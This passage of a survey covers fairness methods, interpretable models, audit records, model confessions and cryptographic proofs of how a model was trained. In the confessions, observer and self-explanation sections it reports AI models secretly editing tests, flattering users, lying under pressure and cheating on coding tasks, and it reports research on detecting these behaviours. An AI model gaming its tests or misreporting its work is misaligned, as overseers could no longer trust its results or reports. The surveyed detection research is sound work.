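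Some of the tests were easy, because with only two racial groups the most accurate model started with a gap below 10 points on four of the five census tasks, and below 1 point on two. The medical data gave wide margins of error. With four groups, the most accurate scores on three of the five census tasks came from a model that already used a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may improve accuracy because they use more computing power. Their study therefore supports starting from the most accurate scores available, which may sometimes mean trying a fairness method too.

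Even so, Cruz and Hardt found no sign of the better trade-off that Ferrara credits to in-processing. Their results are strong evidence against using slow constrained training when a developer has tabular data, knows each person's group and wants similar error rates across groups.

### Choosing thresholds on new data

The method is easy to misuse. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026), an independent researcher, used Fairlearn's threshold tool to aim for demographic parity in 21 combinations of model and dataset. The tool narrowed the gap between groups in only nine of the 14 combinations where the gap began above 20 points, and widened it in three of the four where it began below 5 points.

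Four of the five failures with large gaps came from measuring the difference between the highest and lowest groups, however small those groups were. One test set included a single Native American defendant. When Narla counted only groups of at least 30 people, the gap narrowed in all four.

The remaining failure involved a random forest that predicted students' results. It had memorised its training data, so thresholds chosen on that data didn't suit new students, and the gap grew from 24 points to 36. Thresholds chosen on records left out of its training data cut the gap to less than 1 point.

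Constraints applied during training have the same weakness. If a model makes no mistakes on its training data, its error rates there are already equal across groups, so the constraint has nothing to correct. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows this by comparing Fairlearn's reductions method with its own toolkit, which sets group thresholds on separate validation data. The gaps below are differences in true positive rates on new data.

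| Model and task | Reductions: accuracy | Reductions: gap | OxonFair: accuracy | OxonFair: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, income | 81% | 8.8 points | 81% | 1.1 points |
| Random forest, income | 86% | 7.5 points | 86% | 3.3 points |
| XGBoost, heart attack | 89% | 11.8 points | 87% | 2.9 points |

These models used default settings, and better tuning would probably have made them memorise less. Together with Narla's result, the comparison suggests that much of OxonFair's advantage comes from using data held out from training. This is easy with thresholds because a developer can choose them using a few thousand such records.

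Narla found two other problems. Identical runs gave different results because Fairlearn's tool makes random choices, and its seed is separate from the model's. In a test on consumer loans, the tool also equalised predicted default rates across income groups by raising them all from under 4% to about 40%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Some of that rise came from the tool's settings, which weighted accuracy on defaulters and repayers equally.

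### When the score has lost the useful information

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives cases where correcting decisions after training fails badly. Nathan Srebro co-authored both this paper and the original method. In a version of the paper's example, half of all applicants repay. Group membership alone correctly predicts whether an applicant repays in 95% of cases, a payment record does so in 90%, and their errors are independent.

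A model that outputs only yes or no makes the fewest errors by using the applicant's group and ignoring the payment record. Its answer then depends only on the group, so the only way to correct it to equalized odds is to treat everyone alike, which is right half the time. A model trained with the constraint could instead use the payment record, satisfy equalized odds exactly and be right 90% of the time.

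The failure disappears if the model outputs accurate probabilities. In the group that usually repays, the chance of repayment is 99% with a good payment record and 68% with a bad one. In the other group, it is 32% and 1%. Thresholds of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second would approve exactly the people with good records. But a probability score can lose the same information if the model is too restricted, such as when it may use only one feature. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers generally need to consider fairness during training, and propose a further correction afterwards.

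Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their 11,000 models. They suggest that gradient boosting comes close to the ideal score on tabular data. A developer with a very simple model, or one that returns only decisions, has less reason to expect this.

### When the group is unknown

A lender may not know an applicant's group, or the law may forbid using it. Delaney and colleagues' toolkit can estimate the group with a second classifier, then set a threshold for each estimated group so that the true groups meet the requirement. For a neural network, it can merge the two classifiers into one model. A method in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) instead clusters similar faces and gives each cluster its own threshold.

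Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, avoid estimating the group explicitly. They leave the original model fixed and train a small add-on that adjusts its score using the applicant's ordinary features. The add-on minimises

change from the original predictions + w × unfairness

For linear regression, this gives the same solution as adding the penalty during the original training. Any linear model's squared error is the best model's error plus the squared distance between the two sets of predictions. The best model's error is fixed, so penalised training means staying close to the best model while reducing unfairness. Ţifrea and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider family that includes logistic regression.

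The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the add-on also matched penalised training on them in tests with tabular data. On one income dataset, tracing the full trade-off between error and fairness took 11.7 minutes with the add-on and 85.4 minutes with penalised training. The add-on also did much better when few training records had group labels, because penalised training overfitted the fairness term. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise reports that a correction after training matches in-processing almost exactly.

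The add-on is itself a small model trained with a fairness penalty, so these results cast doubt only on the need to retrain the main model. The add-on can also indirectly treat people differently by group, as the lender's constrained model did through postcodes.

### Other measures, images and text

According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a fixed threshold for each group is optimal for demographic parity and for equal true positive rates. But if approved applicants must repay at the same rate in every group, the best rule for one group may be to approve people below a threshold and refuse those above it, which would be hard for a lender to defend.

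A single threshold doesn't work when there are more than two possible decisions, but a correction can adjust the probability of each decision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, developed one method to use during training and another to use afterwards. They proved that, with enough data and good enough estimates, both approach the same Pareto frontier for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Neither method needs the person's group at decision time. They tested both on tabular data and face images, but compared each only with other methods applied at the same stage.

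Images are a harder test of later correction because the network also learns its own features. *FedFACT* (2025) argues that later correction can't remove bias from those features, and that developers should therefore combine it with changes to training. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tried a combination on two tabular datasets, it generally performed between the two methods used separately.

In *FAIR-SIGHT* (2025), a correction after training did slightly better than two methods applied during training on a large set of celebrity faces. The gap in positive predictions was 16.0 points with ordinary training, 13.0 with adversarial training, 12.5 with a method called FairBatch and 11.5 with the correction, which was also the most accurate. But the paper compares only one result per method, at different levels of fairness, so the comparison doesn't meet Cruz and Hardt's standard. Cruz and Hardt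 left images and text to future work, and none of these studies repeats their full procedure on either.

Some results slightly favour applying constraints during training. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) builds a fairness constraint into a neural network. The network's average squared error in predicting wages was 0.0834, compared with 0.0838 for a method that projects predictions onto the permitted range. A fixed penalty did 11.2% worse than the new method.

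Correction can also work for language models that classify text, such as those that mark comments as toxic. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies it to closed models, which outside developers can't retrain, and includes experiments on GPT-4o. But a chatbot that writes a reference letter makes thousands of word choices and produces no overall score, so there is no single threshold to move. The closest equivalents act on the whole output. Conformal policy control, for example, caps how likely an answer can become.

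## Building models that can be inspected

Penalties, safety tests, constitutions and thresholds all depend on someone stating the requirements in advance, and those requirements are always incomplete. A lender that equalises approval rates between two groups may still turn people down for having taken parental leave, if nobody thought to forbid it. Some researchers therefore give more priority to building models that auditors can inspect for violations nobody anticipated. An auditor might examine the model itself, a record of how the developer trained it, or the model's own report of what it did.

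### Models that a person can read

The simplest readable model is a rule list, an ordered series of if-then statements. The lender's constrained model, which used postcodes to reach equal approval rates, would look like this:

1. If the score band is Low, refuse.
2. If the band is Middle and the applicant lives in group A's postcode, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Anyone who reads the second rule can see how the model uses postcodes. A neural network could make the same decisions, but the rule would be spread over thousands of weights, and an auditor would find it only if they thought to test for it. Rule lists work best on data with a few meaningful columns. They work poorly on images or text, where a single pixel or letter means nothing by itself.

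A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts from the input, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. The developer needs training records labelled with both the concepts and the outcome, and the loss counts errors in both. In the original design, the second step is a weighted sum, so anyone can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction.

Suppose a lender applies such a model to bank statements and approves anyone whose total is above zero. One applicant's result looks like this:

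| Concept | Estimate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| Heavy existing debts | 0.3 | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| Recent parental leave | 0.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | −0.3 |

The lender refuses the application. An auditor who knows that parental leave must not count against anyone can see that it lowered this applicant's total, which would otherwise have been +0.9. The developer can then set the weight on parental leave to zero for every applicant.

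The auditor could spot the problem only because the developer had put parental leave on the list. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a short list also makes the model less accurate, because the model loses any useful information that no concept captures. Some designs recover that information by adding a second channel of unnamed features. A forbidden concept could pass through this channel, so developers also train it to contain nothing about the named concepts.

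The units for named concepts can also leak information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that training rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. In the example, the estimate for steady income might come out slightly lower for people who took leave. The leave would then still count against them after the developer had removed the weight on leave itself. They add a term to the loss that discourages a unit from keeping any information its concept doesn't need.

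### Concept bottlenecks in language models

*Concept Layers* (2025) adds bottleneck layers to an existing language model. These layers express the model's internal state in terms of named concepts, which a person can read or change. The method needs no labelled examples or new learned parameters, and the paper reports that the altered model performs as well as the original and that their outputs agree.

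In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built concepts into their model from the start. The model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and comes from the company Guide Labs. No list of concepts existed for training text on this scale, so they used software to tag millions of documents and merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a model to label over a trillion tokens with those concepts.

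The concept module sits just before the model chooses its words. It splits the score of every candidate token exactly into three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Three extra terms in the loss make the split between named concepts and the unnamed remainder useful. They penalise wrong concept labels, a large remainder, and overlap between the two parts. If the model wrote a reference letter, an auditor could rank the concepts behind each passage and look for any that concern the applicant's sex.

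The developer can also suppress a concept without retraining. But subtracting the concept's contribution raises the score of every token it had been lowering. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their final method therefore lowers the scores of only the tokens that the concept favours.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues tested the module more directly by training smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that it reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale. The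 smallest models are an awkward basis for this estimate, since the module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B.

About 88% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score came through the concept module, but this includes unnamed concepts, so the share a person could read is smaller. Another language model rated how well each named concept matched the words it promoted, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. An auditor can therefore treat the labels as a good but inexact guide to what the model used.

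### Records kept during training

A readable model shows what influenced a decision, but not why the model learned to decide that way. To find that out, an auditor needs to know where the data came from and what the developer did with it. For example, if one group's high default rate dates from years when lenders charged its members more, a record of the data's source and date would help the auditor notice this.

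Common development software already produces much of this record. Experiment trackers such as MLflow can log the settings, code version and results of each training run, and data-versioning tools such as DVC identify the exact files a run used. Hugging Face's training library can use the run's settings and results to draft a model card, a short standard description of a model.

*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) describes what a full record would cover. It divides a project into four phases: defining the problem, managing the data, managing the model, and deployment. At each step, the developer documents the work, keeps versions and names the person responsible. Critical phases end with a justified decision to continue or stop. The auditor can then compare what the team specified with what it built.

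An auditor can use evidence that a developer discloses, such as a model card, or gather evidence by querying the database or the model. Using disclosed evidence means trusting that the developer wrote it correctly. Querying the system lets the auditor check, but it requires the developer's permission. Cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model are an attempt to remove this dependence on trust.

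### Tracing an answer to its training text

Another kind of record links a model's outputs to the text it learned from. An auditor would want to know how an answer would change if a certain document had been missing from the training data. Methods exist for estimating this, but they take far too much computation to use on a training set of trillions of tokens.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which looks instead for exact matches between a model's output and its training data. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. To make this fast, the researchers sort every position in the corpus in advance by the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

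The tool finds every stretch of the model's answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks these by how well they match the whole exchange. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, the model's answer includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The user can open the training documents that contain the same words and judge whether their sources are reliable.

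GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on seven-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on how highly it ranked the true source.

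Steerling-8B retrieves training passages with a similar meaning, which should handle rewording better, but Madsen and colleagues likewise don't claim that those passages caused the output. *DebugLM* (2026) builds the tracing into training by tagging each training example with its source and teaching the model to name the source of its own answers. This helps most with short answers, which give a text search little to match. On one set of test questions, a standard keyword search never identified the right source.

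### Writing out a check against each principle

A model can also produce a record while it works. Constitutional AI uses critique and revision only to prepare training data. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, train a model to do both each time it answers. The model writes a draft, checks it against the principles in its instructions, decides whether to keep or revise it, and writes a final response. An auditor can read the whole sequence and see which principle led to a change.

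The principles come with the prompt, so a school and a hospital can use the same model with different principles. During training, each example came with a random selection from a pool of 125 principles, to teach the model to apply whatever list it receives. In the first stage, GPT-4.1 wrote critiques and revisions of the model's drafts, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them. The second stage used reinforcement learning, with another language model judging whether each revision improved on the draft. Rewarding only improvement would encourage poor drafts that are easy to improve, so the judge also compared each draft with the original model's answer to the same prompt.

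Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on principles that were not in the training data. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the trained models' responses with those of the original models.

| Comparison | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model, with the principles in its prompt | 82.5% to 94.7% |
| Original model, prompted to critique and revise | 66.8% to 86.9% |

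Most of the advantage carried over to medical and financial principles, although one model showed no clear gain over simple prompting in finance. All five models also seriously violated the held-out principles less often than with simple prompting. A majority of human annotators preferred the trained model's response in 85.3% of comparisons, while the judge preferred it in 91.3%, so the judge may slightly favour the trained model.

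The method used an average of 2,148 tokens per prompt, including the input. Simple prompting used 961, and prompting the original model to critique and revise in separate steps used 3,487.

These experiments measured the quality of the answers, not whether the written checks help an auditor find violations. The models revised over 90% of their drafts on prompts chosen to be difficult, so a revision alone is a weak warning sign. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that the final response might not follow from the reasoning above it.

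### Confessions

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a 2025 method in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking to list, on request, any instructions or policies it had broken in its latest response. This second output is called a confession.

The central idea of OpenAI's scheme is to reward the model's answer and its confession separately. Suppose a coding task earns one point if the program passes its tests, and the model passes by secretly editing the tests. If the model lost its point for admitting this, training would favour hiding the edit. Instead, the model keeps the point whatever it confesses, and the reward for the confession depends only on honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the method's advantages and limits in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. They compare it to an anonymous tip line in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), and hypothesise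 that such a reward will teach models to be as honest as possible in their confessions.

ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers used the confession step in 25% of training, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks. The reward for the original misbehaviour stays in place, so the method detects violations rather than preventing them, and someone still has to read the confessions and act on them.

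A related method, self-report fine-tuning, trains a model to admit simple factual mistakes, in the hope that it will also admit more serious things. The result depends heavily on the training data. The original version uses mistakes supplied by the researchers, and it can make a model less reliable about facts. *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* tests using the model's own mistakes instead. This largely fixed the problem, but the model became much less likely to disclose hidden objectives or to stay honest under pressure to conceal something. The researchers found little evidence to explain why.

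### A separate role for reporting

A model can admit only to behaviour it can identify, so *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains a model to describe its behaviour accurately as well as candidly. The researchers added a second role, called the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant that talks to users, but it answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and its training rewards only correct answers.

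The researchers obtained those answers from the assistant's behaviour. In one exercise, the observer saw a prompt and predicted how the assistant would respond, and the researchers checked the prediction against several real responses. In another, they secretly instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the response.

They then tested whether the observer could detect behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. Each score below is the chance that a method rates a random case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random innocent one. Guessing would score 0.5.

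| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A tool that translates the model's internal state into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming. When the researchers asked the assistant the questions directly, its score rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The evidence covers only one model, and the cheating test had just 40 cases. The observer scored lower when it reasoned before answering, at 0.823, about the same as an outside model that also reasoned.

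### Whether explanations match causes

The main objection to all such reports is that a convincing account of a decision may have little to do with what produced it. This objection applies less to concept bottlenecks because the model computes its prediction from the concepts, although a concept's label may not describe all the information it carries. A critique or confession is more text from the same model, and nothing in the architecture ensures that it reflects the cause of the behaviour.

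Researchers usually test an explanation of a model's behavior by changing the supposed cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function called randomNum(max, min). Google's Gemma model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. One explanation is that the names "max" and "min" caused this mistake. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the mistake from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, which supports this explanation.

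Several findings support the objection. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that models gave different accounts of their internal state when a situation was described differently, even though the state, as measured by how they functioned, stayed the same. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) asked five models how willing they would be to take shortcuts, then gave them coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Across 15 combinations of model and pressure, the correlation between stated willingness and actual cheating was only 0.30. With so few combinations, there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one. The paper also notes that a model that has cheated can truthfully report that all tests pass, so a report can mislead without being false.

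Other results suggest that reports can improve. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed small edits that they predicted would change their own answers. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size.

Training can also help make models easier to inspect. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and checked whether the answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wants to be helpful. If "secretly" is added before "stays late", the model may answer that Jordan wants to take credit. The model's explanation should mention the secrecy if the added word changed its answer, and leave it out otherwise.

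Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models for following this rule. The correlation between what influenced an answer and what the explanation mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on a dataset not used in training. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the models to say whether a word would affect their answer, but their explanations still omitted influential words. The improvement transferred poorly between two kinds of influence, inserted words and a user's stated opinion.

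Karvonen and colleagues found a similar difference between predicting and explaining. They trained two Qwen models to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. Training the models to write free-text explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict what an edit would do, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This matters for critiques and confessions, which are also free text.

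It is also unclear whether a model has any special knowledge of itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on data about each other and found that each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. But in the observer study, two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, far below the observer's 0.907. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't settle the question.

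Karvonen and colleagues also gave a predicting model three popular tools for reading a finished model's internal state, and none improved its predictions. The tools often picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but in a check of one tool, its output explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. These results give supporters of building inspection into a model evidence against relying on tools added after training. They don't show that built-in concepts would have done better, because the study didn't test a model like Steerling-8B.

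*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a changed answer in the tests doesn't prove a cause, because a language model may respond differently to the same prompt, or change its answer when someone removes a comma. Karvonen and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling 30 responses to each version and discarding unstable behaviours.

A model's explanation of its own behavior is most useful to an auditor as a lead to check. If a lending model's explanation for a decision is high debt, the auditor can change the debt figure and see whether the decision changes. An auditor can't check some explanations this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had noticed a test. Auditors most need reliable explanations in these cases, but this is also where reliability is hardest to show.

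### What auditors have and what they lack

Even when a model is well designed, someone must have the means to inspect it. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed et al., 2024) catalogues 390 AI audit tools, including guides and databases as well as software. It also reports interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms.

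Most of the effort had gone into setting standards and evaluating systems. Far fewer tools helped people discover harms, communicate results or press for changes. The catalogue has 45 entries for discovering harms, including a public database of AI incidents. This shortage weakens the case for relying on inspection, because an auditor who looks only at standard measures may miss the same harms the developer left out of the constraints.

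The practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own. They had trouble finding suitable tools, applying consistent standards and obtaining trustworthy data. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 auditors, in which 62% used existing tools such as AIF360 but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

The catalogue consists mainly of English-language tools from Western organisations, and its search ended in September 2023, so it predates Steerling-8B, OLMoTrace and confessions. Newer tools may have filled some gaps in evaluation, but they do little to improve auditors' access to data and models. A company's own auditors can usually see both, but their employer may use a favourable audit to give false reassurance. Journalists, researchers and civil society groups are more independent, but they often have to work without the training data, the logs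 or the model's weights.

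## Proving to outsiders how a model was trained

Companies have some good reasons to withhold their training records and models. A lender's records contain private financial details, and a rival could copy its model. But an auditor who receives only the lender's own account has no reason to believe it. The lender might have left the fairness constraint out of training, or shown the auditor a fair model and then used a more profitable one on real applicants. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) calls the second practice model switching. Cryptography can let the lender prove a claim about its model without showing the model to anyone.

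### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The lender runs its model's weights and a random number through a one-way function and publishes the resulting short string, called a commitment. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the lender can't find other weights that would produce it.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a sealed value is true without revealing anything else about the value. An honest lender can always convince the auditor, who has only a negligible chance of accepting a false claim.

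Some commitments can be added together while they are still sealed. Suppose the lender seals each of its 200 decisions as 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. The auditor combines the 100 commitments for group A into a single commitment to their total, and does the same for group B. The lender opens only the two totals, 80 and 50, so the auditor learns that the gap is 30 points without seeing any individual decision. A full proof can hide the totals too and show only whether the gap is below a limit. It must also show that every sealed value is 0 or 1, since replacing one of group A's 0s with −30 would hide the gap. And it must show that each decision came from the sealed model.

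Linking decisions to the model takes the most computation, because the proof has to cover every multiplication inside the model. Random challenges keep the computation needed for checking low. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common technique called sumcheck, which verifies a claim about a long sum. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the number of remaining terms halves. A claim about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a false claim almost certainly fails one of the checks.

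### A decision tree with a proof of fair training

*Confidential-PROFITT* presents a method of this kind for decision trees, which classify people by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Ordinary training picks the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one whose answer most reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Confidential-PROFITT also calculates how much each answer reveals about a person's group, and limits that amount:

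gain = H(before) − average H(after)

Here H measures uncertainty about the group in bits. It is 1 when the two groups are equally common and 0 when only one is present. Suppose a question in the tree is whether an applicant is in the Low band. H is 1 before the question. Afterwards it is 0.96 among the 80 people from A and 50 from B outside the band, and 0.86 among the 20 from A and 50 from B inside it. The weighted average is 0.93, so the answer reveals 0.07 bits about the group. It also reveals 0.22 bits about repayment, so ordinary training would favour this question. Under a limit of 0.05 bits about the group, the algorithm would have to use a different one. It couldn't use postcode, as the lender's constrained model did, because postcode reveals the full 1 bit about the group.

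The company and the auditor then go through these steps:

1. The company trains the tree under the limit.
2. It commits to the tree and the training data, and sends the auditor both commitments.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that the sealed tree is a valid and fair result on the sealed data.
4. If the proof passes, the auditor certifies the sealed tree.

The third step is practical because the company proves a property of the finished tree rather than every step of training, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains. On four standard datasets, including COMPAS, proving either demographic parity or equalized odds took less than two minutes. The method also extends to groups of trees.

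In the experiments, limiting how much each question reveals about group membership made the finished trees fairer. But the limit does not cap the gap in decisions between groups, since several questions that each reveal a little can together separate the groups. It can also rule out the most accurate questions.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) extended proofs of training to XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting. The proof sends every training record through the finished trees, recalculates the totals at each branch and checks that no other split would have scored higher. The trees can be checked in parallel, although they have to be built one after another. Standard XGBoost can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the verifier has no single correct answer to check against. Melissaris and colleagues therefore wrote a version with fixed-precision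 arithmetic, whose accuracy was within 1% of the standard version's. The proof shows that training followed the XGBoost algorithm, which has no built-in fairness constraint.

### Certificates for decisions

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a certificate for the decision they received, rather than certifying how the model was trained. It uses individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive the same decision. The certificate is a distance, and a person from any group would get the same decision as the customer if their other features were within that distance of the customer's.

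Suppose a lender approves people from group A who score above 0.5 and people from group B who score above 0.6. An applicant from A with a score of 0.7 gets a certificate of 0.1, because the decision could change for someone from B whose score is 0.1 lower. An applicant from A with a score of 0.55 gets a certificate of zero, because the lender would refuse someone from B with the same score.

For a neural network, FairProof searches outward from the customer's data until it reaches a point where the decision changes. It repeats the search for each possible group and reports the shortest distance. To reduce the computation the proof requires, it uses a simpler method that can understate this distance but never overstate it. The customer also receives a proof that the decision came from the sealed model. However, the tested networks had at most ten hidden neurons, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge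 that FairProof may be impractical for very large ones.

OATH certifies a model's decisions as a whole and continues to check the model once it is in use. The company first trains any model that produces a score, sets a threshold for each group as Hardt and colleagues proposed, and commits to the result. It then proves that, on data it chooses, the gap between groups is below a limit.

When the model is in use, each customer exchanges signed messages with the company and sends the auditor a commitment to the query and the answer. This adds no zero-knowledge proof to the exchange, which takes about a quarter of a second. Later, the company proves that the gap across all the recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor picks v decisions at random from each group, and the company proves that each one came from the sealed model and matches the customer's commitment. If cheating changed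 the measured gap by e, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − e/2)^v

With 3,800 checks per group, a company that hid one percentage point of its gap would escape detection about five times in a billion. Hiding a quarter of a point would work at most 0.9% of the time. These figures assume that the company, customers and auditor don't collude, and that the company can't invent customers.

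| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | Decision trees | Under 2 minutes per tree | The limit can rule out accurate questions |
| FairProof | Networks with up to 10 hidden neurons | 1.2 minutes per decision on German credit data | None, as the model is unchanged |
| OATH | Logistic regression | 10 to 157 seconds to certify, then about 83 minutes to audit with 7,600 checks | That of separate thresholds |

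Franzese and colleagues estimate that OATH could also audit a network with 42.5 million parameters in under ten seconds per customer query. In *FairZK*, Zhang and Dong (2025) instead prove fairness using bounds they derived for logistic regression and neural networks. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters.

### How much training anyone has proved

Proving how a neural network was trained is far harder, because each training step includes a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an image network. It also reports that a proof of differentially private training can take around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

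The largest language model with a published proof of training appears to have 13 billion parameters, and that proof covers individual fine-tuning steps. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, the VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. VeriLoRA covers only low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

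VaultGemma's training run had 100,000 steps. Proving that many steps at 122 seconds each would take 141 days. Proving VaultGemma's actual steps would take much longer, because they updated every weight and used very large batches. Cryptographic proof of a full pre-training run is therefore still far from practical.

Fine-tuning is more promising. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that take 17 to 31 seconds per step and combine into one certificate for the whole run. The certificate also shows that the developer used only permitted data and kept to set quotas, without revealing the examples. A developer could prove that it fine-tuned a model on an approved set of conversations, but not that the model learned the right behaviour from them.

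Liang and colleagues prove only how the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, the auditor picks test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The score could measure a difference between two groups or how readily the model refuses. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, and this time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. The auditor learns nothing about how the developer reached that score.

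### Secure hardware and repeated training

A faster option is to train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran, and an outsider can check the signature. The data and model can stay private, but the outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the protected software. Anyone who extracted the signing key could produce false statements that look genuine.

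Verifiers can also check training by repeating all or part of it. In one method, several parties run the same training, and if their results differ, a referee finds the step where they diverged and reruns it. In another, called proof of learning, the developer saves the model's weights at regular checkpoints and records the data used between them. The verifier then reruns randomly chosen segments and compares the results with the saved weights.

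Suppose a developer divides training into 1,000 segments and fakes 100 of them. A verifier who reruns 44 randomly chosen segments has a 99% chance of finding at least one fake, using 4.4% of the original computation. But if the developer used forbidden data in only one segment, the verifier would have just a 4.4% chance of finding it.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
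| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography | About 1,000 times the computation of a fine-tuning step |
| Secure hardware | The chip's maker and the protected software | Special chips, with fast computation |
| Repeated training by several parties | At least one of them to be honest | At least one extra training run, and sharing the data |
| Rerunning saved segments | That the sample would catch any cheating | Storage, some retraining, and showing the verifier data and weights |

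Xia and colleagues prefer cryptographic proofs because anyone can check them without trusting hardware. For large models, though, only two of the options here, secure hardware and repeated training, could currently cover a whole pre-training run.

### What a valid proof leaves open

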